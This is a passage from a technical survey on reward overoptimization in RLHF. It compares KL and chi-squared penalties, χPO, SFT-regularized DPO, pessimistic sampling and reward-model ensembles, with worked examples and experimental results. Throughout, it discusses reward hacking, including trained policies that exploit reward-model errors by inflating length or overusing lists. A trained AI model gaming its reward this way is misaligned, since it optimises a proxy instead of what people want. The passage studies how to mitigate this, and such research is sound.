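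*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that KL is too weak to control errors in the reward model and that chi-squared is strong enough. The argument uses A(π), the average of z over responses drawn from π, which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. A(π) is never larger than the coverage coefficient in the section on offline reinforcement learning, because that coefficient was the largest value of the same kind of ratio as z. In the example above, the largest ratio is 500 and A(π) is 250.

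### How far reward errors can grow

Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy. The average error under π is the average of z times the error under π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root-mean-square of z times the root-mean-square error, which gives

average error under π ≤ ε√A(π).

If π always gives the same response y, then A(π) = 1/π_ref(y). Since ε shrinks as 1/√n with more data, this bound scales the same way as the bandit width 1/√(nπ_ref(y)).

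Errors can come close to the bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.001. A response with probability 0.001 under the reference policy could have an error of 0.032, and a policy that gives it half the time would then have an average error of 0.016. With the same ε, a one-in-a-million response could have an error of 1. A policy that gave this response 24% of the time would have the same KL divergence as the first policy, 2.76, but its average error could be 0.24, 15 times as large. Limiting KL therefore does not limit the average error by much.

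The chi-squared penalty does. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so for every β > 0,

ε√A(π) ≤ βA(π)/2 + ε²/(2β).

Subtracting the right-hand side from a policy's estimated reward gives a lower confidence bound on its true value. The last term is the same for every policy, and βA(π)/2 is β times the chi-squared divergence plus a constant. The policy with the highest estimated reward minus β times its chi-squared divergence therefore also has the highest lower bound. By the same steps as in the bandit proof, its regret relative to any other policy π is at most

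ε√A(π) + βA(π)/2 + ε²/(2β).

With β = ε/√A(π), the total is 2ε√A(π), which is twice the width. Huang and colleagues obtain the same bound up to constants. For human comparisons, they apply the argument to the difference in reward between a policy's response and the reference policy's.

In several situations, distance from the reference policy is not equivalent to uncertainty. If labellers compared responses from some other model, ε may be large even on the reference policy's own responses, and staying close to that policy will not reduce it. The best β also depends on ε, which usually shrinks as data accumulate, so a developer who keeps β fixed will still be holding the policy back after the uncertainty has gone.

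The reward model can also be accurate on rare responses. Suppose a policy makes 100 independent choices between a plain and a formal word, and training raises the probability of the formal word from 50% to 66% each time. KL adds across the choices to reach 5.2, while A multiplies to reach about 17,000, so the bound allows an average error of about 130 times ε. The average error could be that large only if the errors were concentrated on responses that are formal in most places. If the reward model's only mistake is to overvalue formality slightly, the average error is far smaller, and the chi-squared penalty is much too cautious.

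### Chi-squared preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

reward of y = β log z(y) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when labellers compare two responses to the same prompt. The developer can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with β log z and choose the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable.

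Huang and colleagues replace log z with z + log z and call the result chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. The added z comes from the chi-squared penalty. They keep the logarithm because the best policy under a chi-squared penalty alone may give some responses zero probability, in which case the formula above no longer holds. They also clip the difference between two implied rewards so that very large ratios cannot dominate the fit.

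The penalties differ most in how far they let a response's probability rise. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a KL penalty allows an increase by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while a chi-squared penalty allows a factor of at most 1 + 1/β = 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with four responses. With 1,000 comparisons, the reference policy gives a₀ with probability 0.5, a₁ and a₂ with probability 0.0005 each, and a₃ otherwise. The developer knows that a₀ is worth 0.5, that one of a₁ and a₂ is worth 1, and that the other two responses are worth 0. About 14% of the time, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data, so both candidate reward functions fit the data equally well and the developer may pick the wrong one. Suppose a₁ is worth 1 but the fitted reward function assigns that value to a₂.

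With β = 0.05, DPO then gives the worthless a₂ 96% of the time. The probability of a₀ falls from 50% to 4%, although a₀ is the best response in the data. χPO gives a₀ more than 99% of the time and a₂ about 0.5% of the time. A larger β helps DPO, but even at its best setting, near 0.15, its expected reward is 0.03 lower than that of always giving a₀. This gap is about ten times that of χPO at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which DPO fails for every β.

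They prove that χPO's regret relative to any policy π is at most of order √(A(π)/n), where n is the number of comparisons, if β is chosen to suit π. The bound omits a logarithmic term for the number of candidate policies and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They know of no way to find the best β from the data. A β chosen without knowing A(π) still gives a guarantee, but the bound then grows with A(π) rather than its square root. The result also assumes the Bradley–Terry model. For preferences that no reward can represent, they prove that good coverage of one optimal policy is not enough for any method.

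Their experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters that summarizes Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often the model's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three training runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
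| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and the difference there is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. In this experiment, χPO tolerated a weak penalty or long training better than DPO did, but it did not produce a clearly better model than well-tuned DPO.

### Supervised fine-tuning as an adversarial penalty

Many developers add a second loss to DPO that makes the preferred responses more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning, the same training that usually produces the reference policy. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives the combined loss from a worst-case rule.

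They score each policy π by the lowest value, over all candidate reward models r, of

η × (reward of π − reward of a baseline − β × KL) + loss(r),

where loss(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons. An imaginary adversary can lower π's reward relative to the baseline, but only by accepting a worse fit. The positive number η sets how much misfit the adversary will accept. This is the softened form of a confidence set that Zhan and colleagues had suggested without a guarantee.

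Finding the policy with the highest such score looks difficult, because each policy needs its own adversary. Liu and colleagues show that under certain conditions the order can be reversed, so that the developer first fixes r and then finds the best policy against it. That policy is

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Its reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z. Since r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, subtracting the baseline's reward from β log Z leaves −β times the average of log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) over baseline responses. The reference policy is fixed, so minimizing this means raising the probability of the baseline responses, which is supervised fine-tuning. The other term, loss(r), becomes the DPO loss.

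In their smallest example, responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a is preferred to b in the only comparison. DPO's loss is lowest when b has probability zero, no matter how the rest is split between a and c, so the policy could produce c, the worst response, half the time. Adding the fine-tuning loss on a moves all the probability to a.

Liu and colleagues prove that regret falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, if the comparisons cover the target policy relative to the baseline. But reversing the order of the maximization and minimization requires the class of reward models to be close to convex. Roughly, for any two candidate reward models, the class must contain one that does at least as well as their average. Huang and colleagues object that language models do not satisfy this condition, and prove that the method can fail without it.

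Their four-response example illustrates the failure. The reward class contains only two functions, one that favours a₁ and one that favours a₂. Both lead to policies with the same probabilities for a₀ and a₃, so the fine-tuning loss on those responses is the same for both. With β = 0.05, both policies give an unseen response 96% of the time. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, the fine-tuning loss would be lower for it, and the resulting policy would give a₀ 99.8% of the time.

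Liu and colleagues tested their method, regularized preference optimization, on two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. The preferred responses lost much less probability than under DPO. In 150 comparisons for each series, GPT-4 rated the new method's responses above DPO's 56% and 54% of the time, but each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation graded from 1 to 10, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 in one series and from 7.69 to 7.92 in the other. These gains are consistent across both series but small.

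### Pessimism when choosing among samples

A developer can also apply the chi-squared penalty without training the language model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how best to choose a response, given a reference policy and a reward model. Below, n is the number of responses drawn for one prompt.

Best-of-n sampling can multiply the probability of a response by at most n, so A is at most n and the average reward error is at most ε√n. A larger n makes a good response more likely to appear, but it also raises this error bound. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best n, regret can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best achievable order is ε. If ε = 0.001, these orders are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring other factors.

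Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that is best under the chi-squared penalty:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these responses is 1.
3. Give every response the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β).
4. Draw up to n new responses, one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − λ)/β, where R is the highest possible score.
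5. Return the first accepted response or, if there is none, one further draw.

Suppose five responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.35, and the weights are 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 2.75. If these five were the only possible responses and equally common, the algorithm would return them with probabilities of about 0%, 5%, 15%, 25% and 55%. Best-of-n would always return the 0.9 response if it appeared in the sample. With β = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.65, and the algorithm also chooses the 0.9 response.

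The number of draws, n, affects only how accurately the algorithm estimates λ and how likely it is to accept a response. Once n is a large enough multiple of R/β, up to logarithmic factors, more draws hardly change the probabilities of the responses it returns. Sampling the same way from the best policy under a KL penalty can take on the order of exp(R/β) draws. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, R/β is 20 and exp(R/β) is about 485 million.

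Huang and colleagues prove that for every sufficiently large n, regret relative to a policy π is at most of order

ε√A(π) + βA(π) + ε²/β.

With the best β, this is of order ε√A(π), and they prove that on some problems no method can have a regret below ε√A(π)/4. They call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", but the guarantee only sets a floor on quality. Quality may still fall as n grows, though never below that floor.

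The experiments used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 8,192 draws per question. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, the small language model used as the reference policy. Each cell lists InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-n second.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, school mathematics | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH, advanced problems |
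|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism has the higher average in 8 of the 12 cells, but most differences are within the reported errors, which are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other two. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model. There, best-of-n's accuracy rose with n and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's kept rising.

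The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each cell but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A developer who stopped at a better n would have lost less. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because each answer is either right or wrong. The best policy then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the largest ratio equals the average ratio. In that case, their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

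### Good but unusual responses

A distance penalty limits the probability of every response that is rare under the reference policy, including excellent ones. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty keeps a response that has probability 0.001 under the reference policy from exceeding 0.011 under the trained policy, even if the response is an excellent proof that the reward model scores correctly.

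Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) object to pessimistic sampling in *Best-of-Tails*, arguing that the right amount of caution depends on how the scores are distributed near the top. They rescale scores to between 0 and 1 and assume that a score is within u of the maximum with probability u^(1/κ), where κ varies by prompt. If κ is 1/4, which they call a light tail, only one response in 10,000 scores above 0.9. If κ is 4, a heavy tail, 56% do.

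With κ = 1/4, the average score is 0.2. Weighting each response in proportion to its score raises this to 0.33, while the best of 1,000 responses scores 0.84 on average. If the scores are accurate, caution gives up a large improvement here. With κ = 4, the average score is already 0.8, so a search can add at most 0.2, and pursuing the highest scores mostly adds risk. Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend optimism for light tails, which here means trusting high scores as best-of-n does, and pessimism for heavy tails.

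Their analysis somewhat overstates how much pessimism lowers the average score, because it models InferenceTimePessimism with weights proportional to the score and omits the threshold λ. With the threshold, the average score for κ = 1/4 is 0.42 at β = 0.1 and 0.77 at β = 0.001. At β = 0.001, the algorithm needs about 350 draws on average before it accepts one. The objection therefore applies mainly when β is too large for the prompt or is the same for all prompts.

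Their own method, Best-of-Tails, adjusts the caution for each prompt. It estimates κ from the candidates' scores with the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for the tails of distributions, then picks a penalty from the Tsallis family, which ranges from KL to chi-squared. The corresponding weights are (1 + (α − 1)x)^(1/(α − 1)), where x is the score divided by the penalty's strength. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight for KL, and at α = 2 it is linear in the score, as with chi-squared. For x = 10, the weight is about 22,000 near α = 1, 36 at α = 1.5 and 11 at α = 2.

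Hsu and colleagues report that Best-of-Tails outperformed fixed optimistic and pessimistic rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, with several reference and reward models. But κ describes only the scores, and the scores in a light tail can all be errors. In the earlier example of a reward model with large errors on 1% of responses, only about 2 in 10,000 scores would lie in the top tenth of the range, so the tail would be light, with κ near 1/4. An optimistic rule would then select one of the wrongly scored responses.

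## Ensembles of reward models

A penalty on distance from the reference policy discourages all rare responses, including those the reward model scores correctly. To penalize only responses whose scores are uncertain, a developer needs to estimate the uncertainty of each score. A common way to do this is to train an ensemble of several reward models and measure how much their scores for the same response differ.

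### Where the differences come from

Training a reward model involves chance. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a new one that produces a single score, and fine-tune the model on comparisons. The new layer starts with random weights, and the comparisons arrive in random order. Both depend on the random seed, so training on the same data with a different seed produces a different reward model. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with identical settings and data, and got widely varying scores for the same correct answer about who created Superman.

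Developers can add variety to the ensemble by training each member on its own bootstrap sample. Each sample contains as many comparisons as the dataset, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models trained this way. Developers can also pretrain a separate language model for each member, but this takes more compute.

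The models in an ensemble are trained on much the same comparisons, so their scores should be close for responses like those that labellers saw. For other responses, each model's score depends partly on its random initialization, so a wide spread suggests that the data do not determine the score. A narrow spread is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because the models may share a mistake.

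The members' scores must also be on a common scale. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so one member might score two responses to a prompt at 3 and 2, and another at −4 and −6. Taking the minimum then always returns the second member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls this step crucial and says that developers often overlook it.

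### Mean, minimum and mean minus variance

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the members' scores:

- Mean optimization uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean and the developer chooses λ.

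The table applies them to two responses with invented scores from five members.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 4, 4, 3, 3, −1 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 3.44 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.99 | 0.88 |

The mean ranks B higher, and the other two rules rank A higher. Choosing A is better if the fifth member has detected a real flaw in B. If the fifth member is wrong and the other four are right, B is worth about 3.5, and choosing A loses 1.5.

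The minimum does not overestimate the response as long as at least one member does not. But one very high score can raise the mean above the true reward, even if all the other members are accurate. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. With a multiplier of 1, this gives 1.86 for A and 0.75 for B.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single worst-case problem. Suppose there are k members with scores r₁, …, r_k, which normally have equal weights of 1/k. An imaginary adversary can choose other weights q₁, …, q_k to lower the average score, but must pay β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The effective reward is the lowest value that the adversary can achieve for

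Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(kqᵢ).

To find it, let Z be the average of exp(−rᵢ/β) over the members, and let wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/β)/(kZ). These w's sum to 1, and rearranging their definition gives rᵢ = −β log Z − β log(kwᵢ). Substituting this for rᵢ turns the adversary's total into

−β log Z + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/wᵢ).

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of q from w, which is never negative and is zero when q equals w. Therefore

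effective reward = −β log Z = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the members. The adversary's best weights are the w's, which are larger for members with lower scores. The same formula holds if a continuous probability distribution describes the uncertainty about r.

If that distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

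effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 1/(2β).

The effective reward approaches the mean μ as β grows, because exp(−r/β) is then close to 1 − r/β and log Z is close to −μ/β. In this limit the adversary makes almost no changes because the penalty for them is too large.

As β approaches zero, the effective reward approaches the minimum score, m. Every term exp(−rᵢ/β) is at most exp(−m/β), and at least one equals it, so Z lies between exp(−m/β)/k and exp(−m/β). The effective reward therefore lies between m and m + β log k, and β log k goes to zero with β.

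The scores of response B are far from normal, so the exact formula and the variance rule differ:

| β | Exact effective reward of B | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −4.28 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a value far below −1, the lowest of the five members' scores. No weighted average of those scores could be that low. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. When β is small and the ensemble has only a few members, the exact formula is sensitive to any single low score.

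They also set β equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty. This leaves no λ to tune, although they acknowledge that β and the KL weight have different roles. Coste and colleagues' settings suggest that the two should stay separate. Their usual KL weight was 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, but they report a reinforcement-learning run with λ = 0.1, 500 times smaller.

### Why the effective reward is not a confidence bound

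Unlike a lower confidence bound, the effective reward has no stated error rate δ. Its penalty of σ²/(2β) equals σ/(2β) standard deviations, so the error rate varies between responses even if the uncertainty is exactly normal. With β = 1, the penalty for a response with a standard deviation of 0.2 is 0.1 standard deviations, and the true reward is below the effective reward 46% of the time. For a response with a standard deviation of 4, the penalty is 2 standard deviations, and this happens 2% of the time.

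If the five members' errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the minimum of their scores would be too high only when all five scores were, which has a probability of 1/32. A search over 12,500 responses would still include about 390 such cases on average. Unlike the widths in the bandit rule, the minimum does not adjust for the length of the search.

The members' errors are not independent in practice. If a small set of comparisons suggests a false preference by chance, every member trained on that set will learn it, so using different random seeds will not reveal the error. Training members on different bootstrap samples would reveal some of it, but Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because training on less data makes each reward model worse.

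The spread is also hard to estimate when the ensemble has few members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five normal draws is typically off by √(2/4), or 71%, of its true value. The multiplier λ therefore has to be tuned like any other training setting.

### Results with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues say they were the first to test ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of responses that a 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote to 46,000 instructions. In a second version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human labellers disagree about 25% of the time. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models that differed only in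 their fine-tuning seed.

Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of models with 44 million parameters achieved final gold scores about 30% higher than the average single model without label noise and 75% higher with it. Overoptimization did not occur with the minimum or the variance rule, but it did occur with the mean when the labels were noisy.

Coste and colleagues also ran a harder test, reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a weight of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower.

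The penalty worked by limiting how far the policy moved towards responses on which the members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth model helped little in most cases. Ensembles still helped when the proxy reward models were larger or had more training data.

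These conditions favour ensembles. The labels were flipped at random, so the errors did not favour any type of response, and, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, there were no biased labellers.

### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five versions of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. The tasks were to summarize Reddit posts, reply as a helpful assistant, and write summaries consistent with their source. They fine-tuned each version five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

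The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But for both Reddit summaries and assistant replies, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time when scoring the same 16. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement on Reddit summaries, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

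Reward models with the same pretraining seed made similar mistakes. When one model selected the best of n responses, models that shared its pretraining seed scored that response higher than models with different pretraining seeds did. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore tends to miss errors that come from pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models. Using the largest reward models for best-of-n sampling of Reddit summaries, they measured how often the selected summary beat one from the unoptimized policy. A still larger reward model judged each pair. The win rate was 85.3% for the average single model, 87.3% for the mean of an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for the mean of one with different pretraining seeds.

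The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons, so it could share the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had PaLM 2, a general language model, judge the responses as well. In best-of-n sampling, PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' choices to single models' choices on both tasks where they used it. The advantage of ensembles with different pretraining seeds over those with different fine-tuning seeds was statistically significant for Reddit summaries but not for assistant replies.

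The choice among mean, median and mean minus standard deviation made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall. More cautious rules did slightly better only for Reddit summaries with the smaller reward models. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from averaging out the members' separate errors, which does not require pessimism.

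In reinforcement learning, true quality (as measured by the larger reward model) often fell with single reward models, and in many cases with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. When the members had different pretraining seeds, it fell only for the smallest reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the larger reward model. Neither kind of ensemble helped much with factual consistency.

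These results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues. One reason may be that real human preferences are harder to learn than a gold model's labels. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a separate policy to near convergence for each KL weight. Coste and colleagues plotted their curves from measurements taken during a training run, when the policy may not yet have learned to exploit every weakness in the reward model.

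### Faults that the members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in style that reinforcement learning had caused, using reward models with 770 million parameters. They found five that the ensemble did not prevent:

| Task | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Assistant replies | About 50% of replies became lists, compared with 8% of responses in the human comparisons |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
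| Reddit summaries | The amount of text copied from the post doubled |
| Factually consistent summaries | Summaries became shorter |
| Factually consistent summaries | Fewer summaries included numbers |

Labellers' preferences did not account for most of this. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses, and preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.

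An ensemble can miss such a fault. Suppose the training summaries have about 30 words, and five members have learned to add 0.09, 0.095, 0.10, 0.105 and 0.11 points for each extra word. For a padded summary of 130 words, they add between 9 and 11 points. Taking the minimum still adds 9 points for the padding. The variance is only 0.5, so the variance rule with λ = 0.5 adds 9.75 points, and its score keeps rising with length until the summary is about 2,000 words too long.

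Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimization moves the policy into these regions.

The evidence on shared faults has a gap because the ensemble in this analysis used the mean. Lists reached about 50% for only three of its five members, so a more cautious rule might have limited the lists, though it could hardly have prevented a fault that all five members rewarded strongly.

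### Penalizing changes where the members disagree

Banerjee and colleagues use the spread to decide how closely the policy must follow the reference policy. In their version of PPO, the objective for a response y is

score(y) − variance(y) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

so raising a response's probability costs more when the reward models disagree about it. With a general penalty weight β, the best policy for one prompt is

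π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((score(y) − c)/(β × variance(y)) − 1),

where c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Banerjee and colleagues omit c from their formula, but it does not cancel when the variances differ. Without it, adding the same number to every score would change the policy. A response with a score of −1 and a variance of 4 would also do better than one with the same score and a variance of 0.5, which is the opposite of caution. With c included, a response with an extremely high variance ends up with about 37% of its reference probability, almost regardless of its score.

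They tested the method on GPT-2, a small, older language model, with an ensemble of ten reward models. They also tested it on two newer models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B. For these, they prompted other language models for a range of plausible scores for each response and used its width as the uncertainty. For each pairing, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted penalty.

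The true reward varied less between runs with the weighted penalty. But the weighting also makes the penalty stronger wherever the variance exceeds 1, and any stronger penalty tends to make runs more alike, so the smaller spread alone does not show that measuring the variance of each response helped.

### Tests on newer models

*RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with two ways of estimating uncertainty from a single model, using Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. No method was best in every case, and the choice of starting model mattered most. Ensembles that share one frozen language model and train only small separate output networks did much better when that model had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. The comparison does not test whether any of these methods prevents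 overoptimization.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used five reward models from three families to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, by the minimum for 13, and by the best single model for 9. None of the other rules differed from the mean by more than chance could explain. Averaged over all the possible single models, the gain from using five was 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the test could not have detected small differences between the rules.

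In a separate test, they estimated how much independent information an ensemble contains. If the errors of J members have equal variances and an average correlation of ρ, then averaging them reduces the error variance as much as

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. Four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1/0.56, or 1.8. The estimate may be too low, because another reward model stood in for the truth, and its own errors would look like errors that all four members shared. They also prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error.

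*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared the three rules of Coste and colleagues on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Ensembles of four reward models predicted human choices between assistant replies with an accuracy of 55.0% using the mean, 54.8% using the minimum and 54.6% using the variance rule. The single reward model was 44.6% accurate, which is worse than guessing, so the comparison with it is little evidence of how much ensembles improve a competent reward model.

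### Cost and independence

An ensemble of five separate reward models needs five times the memory and computation of a single model to score each response. Training the members takes relatively little computation if they all start from the same pretrained model, but members with different pretraining seeds each need a full pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others would not have to repeat these runs.

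Several researchers have tried to keep the benefits of ensembles while using less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trains one language model with three separate output layers. In a PPO test with a gold reward model, this did about as well as three complete reward models. Fu and Xue train several copies of some layers inside one reward model, then average the copies' weights, so scoring takes no more computation than with an ordinary reward model. Their best version reached 57.6% on the assistant comparisons. During PPO, its gold score was generally higher than the ensembles' scores but still fell after peaking.

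Research on offline reinforcement learning gives more reason to doubt ensembles designed to save compute. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies ensembles of neural networks that estimate Q-values. Each network learns to predict a target, which is an estimated Bellman backup. In a common design, all the networks share a pessimistic target, computed from either their lowest estimate for the next state or their mean estimate minus a standard deviation. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead compute each network's target from its own estimate, and apply pessimism only when choosing actions.

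Shared targets can accidentally cause optimism. Suppose the estimates for two situations have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and lowering the target for the second by 1 raises the estimate for the first by 0.9 because of how the network generalizes. A shared pessimistic target lowers the second by 2, which raises the first by 1.8. Subtracting the first situation's own standard deviation of 1 still leaves its estimate 0.8 higher than it would be without pessimism. With separate targets, each network's own errors carry through the calculation. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation for the first situation is √(1² + 1.8²), or 2.06, so its lower bound is 2.06 below the mean.

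Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that shared targets can produce optimistic values in very wide networks, and that separate targets rule this out. They also simulated 1,000 random problems with a linear model, and shared targets produced at least one optimistic value in 221 of them.

The difference was large on a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to cross a maze from recordings of other journeys. On two versions of the largest maze, 64 networks with separate targets scored 72.6 and 71.4, four networks with separate targets scored 46.8 and 58.2, and the best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5. Shared targets failed completely on the maze tasks with either number of networks, although the code for shared and separate targets differed by only two lines. On easier tasks, where the recordings resembled demonstrations of the desired behaviour, using more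 than four networks made no noticeable difference.

They then tried ensembles that need less compute, including one network with many output layers. With 64 members, this network trained eight times as fast as separate networks. These ensembles were competitive on the easier tasks, but with most settings they failed on the mazes.

The problem with shared targets does not arise in RLHF, because reward models learn directly from human comparisons and not from their own predictions. The failure of ensembles that save compute may be more relevant, because output layers that share a network also share whatever that network has failed to learn. The reward model with three output layers performed as well as an ensemble of three complete models, but the test did not include members with different pretraining seeds, which had given Eisenstein and colleagues their best results.

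## Uncertainty estimates from a single reward model

Several groups estimate the uncertainty of a score from one reward model to avoid the extra computation an ensemble requires. Most use the model's internal features. The last layer before the output turns each prompt and its response into a long list of numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

### Widths from last-layer features

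If the features are treated as fixed, the reward is linear in them, and the confidence ellipsoid for linear rewards applies. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), give a response with features e the width

b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the comparisons.

The constant b sets the size of the ellipsoid. As in linear offline reinforcement learning, the width is larger for responses whose features point in directions with little data.

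Suppose there are two features, and M has 10,000 and 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Response A has features (3, 0.5) and response B has (0.5, 3). The square roots are

A: √(3²/10,000 + 0.5²/25) = 0.10,

B: √(0.5²/10,000 + 3²/25) = 0.60.

With b² = 10, one of the values Zhang and colleagues tried, the widths are 0.33 for A and 1.90 for B. If the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2, the lower bounds are 0.67 for A and 0.10 for B, so the LCB rule picks A.

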